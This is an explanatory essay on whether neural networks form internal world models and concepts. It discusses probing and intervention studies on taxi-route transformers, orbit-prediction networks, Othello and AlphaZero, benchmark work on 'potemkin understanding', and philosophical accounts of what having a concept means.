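| Legal next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns forced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

They also tried to draw the map that the networks' routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when they could not explain a route without one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map was a tangle of streets that crossed over others, and some streets labelled north-west ran east. When the researchers instead took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as the network's, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very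 far from recovering the street map of New York.

They found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on artificial games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at once, although the earlier tests had shown little difference between them.

By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a network recovers a map if it can generate all and only the routes that the map allows. The Manhattan networks do not, so the verdict on them is correct by that definition. But this does not show that the map inside the network is incoherent. A driver may have an accurate street plan but sometimes mistake one corner for another. She will occasionally try to turn into a street that isn't there, and anyone who reconstructed her plan from her turns would draw a street in the wrong place.

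### A faithful map that the network uses

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network is much like this driver. To get a characteristic direction for each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many visits to it and subtracted the average over all intersections. At layer 18 of 48, they could identify the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this was right at least nine times in ten on rides they had kept aside.

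The researchers tested whether the network uses these directions by changing its internal activity while leaving the ride the same. Suppose the destination is one block north of one corner and one block west of another, and the ride ends at the first corner, so the right move is north. The researchers subtracted the first corner's direction from the activity at layer 11 and added the second corner's. If the network uses the direction as a record of where the taxi is, it should now go west.

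In 200 trials, the network made the move that suited the new position 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when the researchers inserted directions for random intersections. They then tested every intersection they could. The edit worked in at least one trial for 99.3 per cent of intersections, and in more than half the trials for 94 per cent. The 94 per cent figure is more informative because a single success is a lenient test.

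A map needs streets as well as places, so they also looked for the streets. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. For 76.6 per cent of streets, it was the direction for the correct next intersection, and for 93.3 per cent the correct one was among the top five. They then trained linear probes to read, from the network's activity during ordinary rides, where each legal move would lead. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections excluded from their training, even for moves the taxi did not make. When the researchers shuffled the answers, accuracy fell to 0.03 per cent. So the network carries some information about the present state and also about the effects of actions, which Richens and colleagues require of a world model.

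The network's map and marker don't give a direction of travel, but it also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern of activity whose angle corresponds to the direction of the destination. They could read this direction with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass themselves, the taxi followed the new direction, again with a typical error of 18 degrees after 12 moves. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but it reached distant destinations on only 23 per cent of rides instead of 94 per cent. Making legal moves and reaching distant destinations are therefore partly separate abilities with separate inner causes.

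The study's interventions matter because a readout can recover information that the network may not use. A linear readout recovers the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from their directions, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.988. But the same readout reaches about 0.5 on a network with random weights. The study showed that the trained network uses the intersections and the compass, but not that it uses the coordinates.

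### Why the taxi still goes wrong

The network has 1,600 numbers at each layer to represent more than 4,500 intersections, and nearly all the variation among the intersections' directions lies in 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition, so strengthening one partly strengthens others. This usually does no harm because the signal for the true position is by far the strongest. When that signal weakens and the background noise grows, the direction for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network then outputs a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position.

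This happens mainly on unusual rides. Rides typically began nine moves from their destination in training, but 32 moves away in the test that produced the tangled map. A network that has learned to wander may still be far from its goal late in such a ride. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary positions and 5.4 per cent of test positions, but they account for 57 per cent of the rides that leave the street network.

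Most slips are harmless, because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar directions in the network's activity. If the network confuses two corners where a taxi can go only north or east, its next move will be legal at both. It can then recover its place from the positions it passed through recently. When the researchers removed those earlier positions from its activity, their accuracy in reading its current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they kept the last six, accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

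If weak position signals cause the mistakes, strengthening them should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In the test with 75 per cent forced turns, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

The compression score had seemed the clearest sign of incoherence, so the researchers examined it separately. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, including the 94 that failed, the network's activity showed the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, in the continuations of the routes. A pair passes only if the network gives every step of 30 continuations a probability above 1 per cent after both routes. This test is severe, since a pair would pass only about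 22 per cent of the time if each continuation had 50 steps and each step had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of passing. When the researchers kept the two routes and moved the destination from a few blocks away to the far end of the city, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the random-walk network contains an incoherent map, but weaker evidence that the network can navigate Manhattan well. The repair requires an experimenter who already knows where the taxi is, and even with it, more than a quarter of the rides with forced turns fail. Organised knowledge should cover new cases, such as a long ride with many detours. A competent driver can manage such a ride, so the network navigates the city imperfectly even though its map is good.

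### Good routes from a weak map

The networks trained on shortest routes are closer to the opposite case. They find efficient routes between places they have not seen paired before, but Beckmann and colleagues found much less of a map inside them:

| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
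| Position edit works in more than half of trials | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Complete set of legal moves recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error in steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The compass is the exception, since it works in all three networks. A rough sense of direction may help a lot on shortest routes in a city laid out mostly as a grid. It would help little after a wrong turn, and these networks fail almost completely when detours are common.

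The difference is probably due to the routes, not the size of the networks. The network trained on shortest routes was smaller than the others and had far less training data, but the one trained on varied shortest routes had the same design as the random-walk network and processed more text in total. Random walks include places and approaches that an efficient driver avoids, so a network trained on them benefits more from telling intersections apart.

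The weak maps still contain information about location, however. In the 2024 study, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time in the network trained on shortest routes. Most of the figures in the table rely instead on the average direction for each intersection, which is a cruder way to read that network's activity.

### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses early in the seventeenth century, which allowed good predictions decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would also learn the force behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were excellent, with an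 R² above 0.9999.

They trained copies of the network a little further on new tasks and studied how it generalised, rather than looking inside it. They reasoned that a learner's guesses from small amounts of data reveal what it treats as similar. In one test, they made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the planet's true state, such as its position and velocity relative to the sun. A network that had organised its knowledge around that state should have given similar answers for similar states. The actual network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

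In another test, they gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that matched its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

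where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers applied the same method to a simple learner that had access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time.

The experiment shows that the network could predict accurately without being able to work with forces in a new task. It does not show what the network contained. Vafa and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a probe may find several structures without showing which one the network relies on. But the taxi study is a reason to be cautious about concluding that a network lacks a structure because it fails a behavioural test.

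In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the orbit network and found a more basic problem in how it represented position. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. The network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it only partly succeeded. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its symbols had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

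They then trained new networks on simpler simulations, giving them coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to past positions so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits well, but what they contained depended on how far back they could look. The table shows roughly how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity, as R²:

| | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
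|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Shape of the ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |

Given a long history of a planet's positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it has to compute how the planet's motion is changing at that moment, which is what Newton's law describes. The networks given a long history were better at predicting far ahead, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

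This is a good explanation of why the original network lacked forces, but it leaves two gaps. Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so they showed that the quantities can be read from the networks but not that the networks use them. Their simulations also kept the pull of the sun constant, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa's networks had to handle suns and planets of different masses. In addition, an R² of 0.9 is high, so each network carried a good deal of information about both quantities, and the networks differed in how precise that information was.

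The two studies together suggest that it is a mistake to ask whether such a network has "the" model of its domain. A network that represents ellipses accurately has organised knowledge of orbits, even though it lacks the model physicists prefer, but it is no help in finding the force on a comet.

### Positions grouped by what can follow

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled sequences of moves and checked how it labelled others. A network that had organised its knowledge around the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One without that training scored 0.71, so learning to predict moves had not helped.

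The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping together boards with the same legal moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks also gave two different boards more similar labels when the same moves were legal on both.

Despite these results, such a network may have learned the board as well as which moves are legal. The taxi network groups intersections in the same way while still distinguishing nearly all of them, and the grouping protects it from its own mistakes. In one training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network learned to group intersections by their legal moves before it learned to separate them. The grouping may therefore be an early stage in learning a map, or a way of storing one, and a test that detects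 only the grouping doesn't show whether the finer distinctions are present.

### Arithmetic by many rules

Children learn a compact procedure for subtraction, working column by column from the ones and borrowing when necessary. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that the language models they examined instead solve arithmetic problems with a collection of rough rules. They describe individual units in the models by the results that activate them and the answers they promote. For example, one unit in a late layer promotes answers such as "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it under two rules, one about the form of the result and one about results between 4 and 6.

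Rules like these can produce an exact answer even though each is vague. Suppose a model subtracts 68 from 226. One group of units might support results between 155 and 165, and another might support results that end in 8. Only 158 fits both, so it gets the most support. The same units help with many different sums, so this isn't a lookup table. It isn't the school procedure either, and nothing guarantees that the rules will pick out one answer for numbers unlike those in training. Correcting one rule would also leave the others unchanged, whereas a child who comes to understand borrowing improves at every sum that needs it.

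In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues described a more extreme contrast, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures. Both kinds drew almost the same image, but the bred networks tended to have separate parts for separate aspects of it. For example, altering one connection in a network that drew a skull could open the skull's mouth. In the trained networks, these aspects were split up and mixed together, which the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation". They hypothesize that large models may have the same defect, though a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model.

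The two kinds of network behave differently only when someone changes them or gives them a new task. A network with a separate part for the mouth should be much easier to adapt to a drawing with the mouth open.

### Readable directions and usable ones

The taxi networks show why it would also be a mistake for researchers to ignore behaviour and trust their probes. In a separate experiment on the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues compared three ways of finding a direction for each intersection: a trained linear probe, the simple average they used elsewhere, and an average adjusted for the overall spread of the activity.

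| Method | Reads the position correctly | Moves the taxi when inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |
| Simple average | 53.9% | 35.5% |
| Adjusted average | 69.6% | 4.5% |

The best method for reading the position was not the best for changing it. A probe can use any feature that helps it tell intersections apart, including features that have little effect on the rest of the network. Someone could conclude from the first column alone that the network represents its position well, or from the second alone that it barely does. It is more sensible to say that much of the information is there but the network makes limited use of it in the form these methods find.

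Behavioural scores can also mislead in the other direction. Very early in training, one network scored 0.40 on compression, close to its final score of 0.48, although fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on the streets. It treated two routes to the same corner alike because it made the same mistakes after both. Two smaller networks trained on random walks drove better than the large one, although their maps were no better. They lost track of their position less often, perhaps because they had trained for longer.

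Even when probes and edits both indicate that a network has a map and uses it, researchers can only find out how much it can do with that map by testing it on a wide range of tasks, including ones unlike those it was trained on.

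## What "concept" means in claims about language models

Researchers who study large language models use "concept" in two senses. In interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks work internally, the word usually has the representational sense, a direction or pattern in a model's activity. People who write benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, usually use the grip sense, in which a model has a concept if it can define it, recognise examples of it and produce new ones. Both uses are reasonable, but studies from 2025 and 2026 describe models that seem to do well by one standard and badly by the other.

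### Concepts as patterns of activity

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked for concepts with a "reverse dictionary", which goes from a description to a word. The researchers give the model a few descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the right answer is "moon". They treat the activity that the new description produces in the model as its representation of the concept. Starting from descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat".

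LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the intended word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24. To test whether the model was only copying, the researchers included an example that paired the test description with a wrong label, such as a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the letter. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, although nothing in the prompt connected that word with the description.

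They also measured how similar the model's representations of different things were to one another. Once the model had read about 24 examples, the pattern of similarities hardly depended on which examples they were. The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two concepts are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. When people picked the odd one out of three things, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

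These results are good evidence that the model forms stable internal states whose relations resemble those among human concepts. It is less clear how much these states contribute to what the model can do. Xu and colleagues found that models whose structure was more similar to LLaMA3-70B's did better on tests of understanding and reasoning. But larger models trained on more data tended to have more similar structure and better scores, so the structure may not explain the scores. A more direct test would be to alter the structure inside one model and see how its answers change.

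### Concepts as something a model can use

A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands haikus may simply ask for a definition. This usually works because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks that the lines have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and also write haikus with a syllable too many. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this observation into a definition. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of strings S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if

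f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

The name comes from the story of Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. The model passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

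To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The table gives the approximate percentage of wrong answers on these tasks for four of the models and for all seven combined.

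| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The published figures for classifying are twice the actual error rates, because the researchers rescaled them so that guessing would score 1. The models classified about 72 per cent of the examples correctly, though readers may take the overall figure of 0.55 to mean that they were usually wrong.

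That is still a poor result if people who can define the concept rarely make such mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues support this assumption with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they do not report human scores on the same test. Some of the errors, such as the failed rhyme, are odd. Other cases are less clear, since students often learn the definition of a Nash equilibrium before they can find one, and experts may disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias.

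The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that met it were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a severe test of understanding, since a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would do so only about 35 per cent of the time.

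*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, makes a similar point about comparing models with people. Scientists have long devised tests for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, and can use the same tests on machines. But current models show a pattern of successes and failures unlike that of any natural intelligence. The abstract suggests that these differences may reveal something essential to human concepts that earlier research mostly overlooked.

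### From inconsistent answers to inconsistent representations

In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme like "worm" and "swarm"). In a separate query, they asked the same model whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

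The researchers conclude that models contain "conflicting representations of the same idea". The test does not establish this, because they examined only the models' answers. GPT-4o could have two incompatible representations of a slant rhyme, or a single accurate one that it uses when judging a pair of words but not when choosing them. The researchers infer a faulty inner representation from a failure of command, just as someone might infer that a child has an inner symbol for dogs from the child's skill with them.

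The rates also don't describe language models in general. The models tested were all released by early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself in this test, so training a network on text does not inevitably produce this kind of inconsistency. But o3-mini did much worse in a different test, in which models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, wrote both correct and slightly wrong answers, and then graded those answers. Its grades differed from the intended ones about a third of the time.

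### Representations that a model does not carry over

*Potemkin Understanding* tests what models can do but not what they represent. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) measures both. The researchers assigned unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", to the squares of a hidden grid or the points of a hidden line. For a grid, the model reads a long list of words produced by moving at random from one square to a neighbouring one, but it isn't told that there is a grid. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had already found that, after enough of this text, the model's activity for the words comes to mirror the hidden layout.

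One measure of this is how close together neighbouring words are in the model's activity:

energy = (sum of squared distances between neighbours) / (sum of squared distances between all pairs).

Suppose four words lie along a line in the order A, B, C, D, and the model's activity places them at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The squared distances between neighbours add up to 3 and those between all pairs add up to 20, so the energy is 3/20, or 0.15. If the activity instead places A, B, C and D at 0, 3, 1 and 2, the energy is 14/20, or 0.70. Random arrangements of these positions average 0.5, so a low value shows that the activity reflects the line.

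Lepori and colleagues tested three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, all open models. The models could reliably continue a list of words with one from a neighbouring square when the list began their own reply. They struggled when the same list was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply. Yet their activity mirrored the layout about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the second.

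The researchers then added a task. After the list, the model saw several examples of a rule, such as "replace each word with the one two squares below it", and had to apply the rule to another word. Because the words were arbitrary, the model could find the answer only by using the layout. All four models did poorly, though accuracy on four-by-four grids reached about 40 per cent for both one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, a model could get about 30 per cent by choosing any word that had appeared next to the given one. This shortcut does not work for two-step rules, and a random guess among the 16 words would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The models therefore probably made some use of the layout.

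The models' failures do not seem to come mainly from misunderstanding the rule, since accuracy was usually much higher when the researchers listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt, and above 75 per cent for some models on the smaller grid. The models' activity for a word also reflected the grid less faithfully when the word appeared in the examples of the rule than when it appeared in the original list. The models had formed a map while reading the list, but had not fully carried it over to the words they then had to use it on.

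Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if researchers can read it from the model's activity but it plays no causal role in the model's response. They conclude that the maps are "largely inert" in these tasks. This is a plausible explanation of the failures, but the experiments did not alter the maps, so they did not measure their causal role directly. The maps also differ from the idle units in the hallway network, which nothing ever used, because whether a model uses its map may depend on the task. It may use the map to continue the list but fail to use it for the rule.

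Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, but only on lines. The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. Some were fairly accurate on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates, so again the difficulty was not in applying the rule. The researchers could not examine these models' internal activity, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a list. The descriptions usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which counted as correct even if the words were in the wrong places. Newer models may do better, but we could credit them with command of the grid only if they passed this kind of test, even if they had a good internal map.

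### A vector in AlphaZero and a skill in grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could learn from what it had discovered. They defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represented it as a vector, a direction in the program's activity. They then strengthened such vectors inside AlphaZero to test their effect on its play.

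The program's activity contains far too many directions for anyone to examine one by one. The published version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how the researchers used an optimisation method to find candidate vectors. They then kept those that another program could learn from examples and that contained something missing from human games.

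Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four solved a larger share of further positions of the same kinds. With only four players, it is hard to rule out that practice on difficult positions would have helped them anyway, but the result suggests that humans can learn at least some of AlphaZero's knowledge.

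The grandmasters saw positions and good moves, and had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common. They never received a vector of numbers describing AlphaZero's activity, which would have been useless to them. If the training worked, what began as a representation in AlphaZero became an ability in the players. They may also have formed new mental representations, but the experiment measured only how well they chose moves.

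Saying without qualification that AlphaZero and a grandmaster now "share a concept" would be misleading. Their physical states are completely different, and they could share either the content of those states or only an ability to find similar moves in similar positions. The test of another program's learning raises the same issue, because Schut and colleagues decided whether a vector was worth teaching by the ability that program could gain from the vector's examples.

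### Understanding that begins with features

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz try to connect the item with the command in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They describe three levels of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model forms a feature, usually a direction in its activity, that connects the many ways in which something can appear.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
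- **Principled understanding:** the model stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a general procedure that connects them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the lowest level is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It becomes active for descriptions of the bridge in many languages and for photographs of it, and strengthening it changes the model's answers. A feature for famous landmarks in general could also respond to these descriptions and photographs, so the researchers who found the feature checked that it was strongly active only for this bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns such a feature because telling this bridge from others helps it predict text, and a distinction that never improved its predictions would not survive training.

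On their account, the item comes with a simple form of command from the start, because a feature lets the model treat different descriptions as about the same thing. This is close to Millikan's idea that to have a concept is to be able to recognise the same thing again. The higher levels add more of what the grip sense requires. The strongest evidence for the highest level comes from "grokking". In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then suddenly succeeds on new ones after much more training. The network often becomes simpler inside as this happens, as we would expect if it had replaced memorised answers with a general procedure.

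Researchers do not always know whether they have found a model's real features. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that this method sometimes splits one feature into several, merges features that should be separate, or picks up statistical accidents.

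Their levels also do not fit easily with the benchmark results. GPT-4o could state the rule for an ABAB rhyme, which seems to show a grasp of the principle, but could not reliably follow it. The best reply is probably that stating the rule requires only a remembered fact about rhyme schemes, and that a model grasps the principle only if one of its procedures produces the rhymes. If so, we cannot tell a model's level from how sophisticated its output is. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that models may use several mechanisms in parallel for a single task, which makes their understanding very unlike a person's. A model might therefore work at different levels on two questions about the same subject.

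### Concepts as a place in a practice

Some philosophers think this whole search is misdirected. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words have meaning through their use in shared practices, and on Robert Brandom's account of reasoning as a social activity. When a doctor says that a patient has arthritis, she takes on a commitment. Colleagues can ask for her reasons, and she is responsible if her carelessness harms the patient. A language model can produce the same sentence, but on Fenoglio's account it makes no commitment by doing so. On this account, only people can judge the sentence, rely on it and answer for the result, and it has meaning through what they do with it.

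Fenoglio's argument differs from those of Dreyfus and Brooks, who thought that bodily skill could do much of what others attributed to representations. A robot with a body could in principle acquire such a skill. According to Fenoglio, no improvement to the machine could supply what is missing, because taking part in a practice is a position among people who hold one another to account, not a capacity. Similarly, being a judge requires an appointment as well as knowledge of the law.

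Fenoglio applies this even to experiments in which researchers insert a representation of a known concept into a model's activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. Models can sometimes report the inserted concept, though unreliably. Fenoglio accepts that this shows a causal link between an inner state and a report, but denies that it makes the report a commitment. He thinks no test of behaviour could do so, though he leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems a place in such practices.

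The argument is a good reason not to treat a model's statement as testimony from someone who will stand behind it, but it is harder to accept as an account of concepts. Nobody holds a rat to account for where it looks for food, and a small child starts to recognise dogs long before anyone asks her for reasons. Fenoglio could reply that neither has concepts in the full sense. But we would still need words for the difference between a rat that has learned a place and one that has learned a turn, or between a model that can use a hidden grid and one that cannot. These differences do not depend on the rat's or the model's position in human society.

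### Three common claims

If a model *has the concept* of a slant rhyme in the representational sense, some internal state stands for slant rhymes and the model uses it to represent them. A selective probe for the state provides initial evidence, but the state should also respond to slant rhymes in different kinds of poem, and not to full rhymes or to poetry in general. The best evidence would be that changing the state makes the model write or recognise slant rhymes, or stop doing so, while its other abilities stay the same.

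In the grip sense, the claim is that the model can do what people who understand slant rhymes can do: define them, pick them out, write them, repair a bad one and explain what was wrong with it. The relevant evidence is how well the model does all these tasks on examples unlike those in its training data, preferably compared with how well people do them. A correct definition is especially weak evidence, because definitions are common in training text. Since command comes in degrees, saying which of these tasks the model can do, and how often, is more informative than saying that it has the concept.

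The claim that a model *has no concept* of something is harder to support in the representational sense. Failed probes are strong evidence only if the same probes succeed on a similar model that has the information. Wrong answers are not enough, because the open models that failed with the hidden grids still represented them. In the grip sense, wrong answers are evidence, but a few show only that the model's command of a concept is incomplete, as it was for the models that misclassified 28 per cent of examples. Some people who make this claim mean, as Fenoglio does, that the model has no place in a human practice. No probe or benchmark result could be evidence against that, so they should not cite a model's mistakes as evidence for it.

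People also say that a model *only has heuristics*, meaning rough rules that work in common cases. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that some people attribute the models' success to human-like capacities and others to "shallow pattern matching". As a claim about what is inside the model, "only heuristics" means that many local rules produce its answers and that it has no general representation of the subject. Finding the local rules supports the first part but not the second, since the Othello network uses such rules to work out an explicit representation of the board. The second part needs evidence that the rules lead directly to the answers, without producing any such representation on the way.

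As a claim about command, it means the model succeeds only where the usual shortcuts work. We can test this with cases where the shortcuts fail, such as the two-step rule on a hidden grid or a taxi ride with many forced detours. One version of the claim can be true when the other is false. A large enough collection of rough rules might cover nearly every case, while a model with one general procedure might still fail on long problems because it loses track of where it is.

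The model may also have tacit knowledge of the rule, in the sense that Budding defends, which falls between separate heuristics and an explicit rule. One test is to correct a model that subtracts badly on a few subtraction problems that require borrowing. If it then gets other such problems right, something inside it probably connects them. If it improves only on the problems it has practised, it is much more plausible that it has only heuristics.
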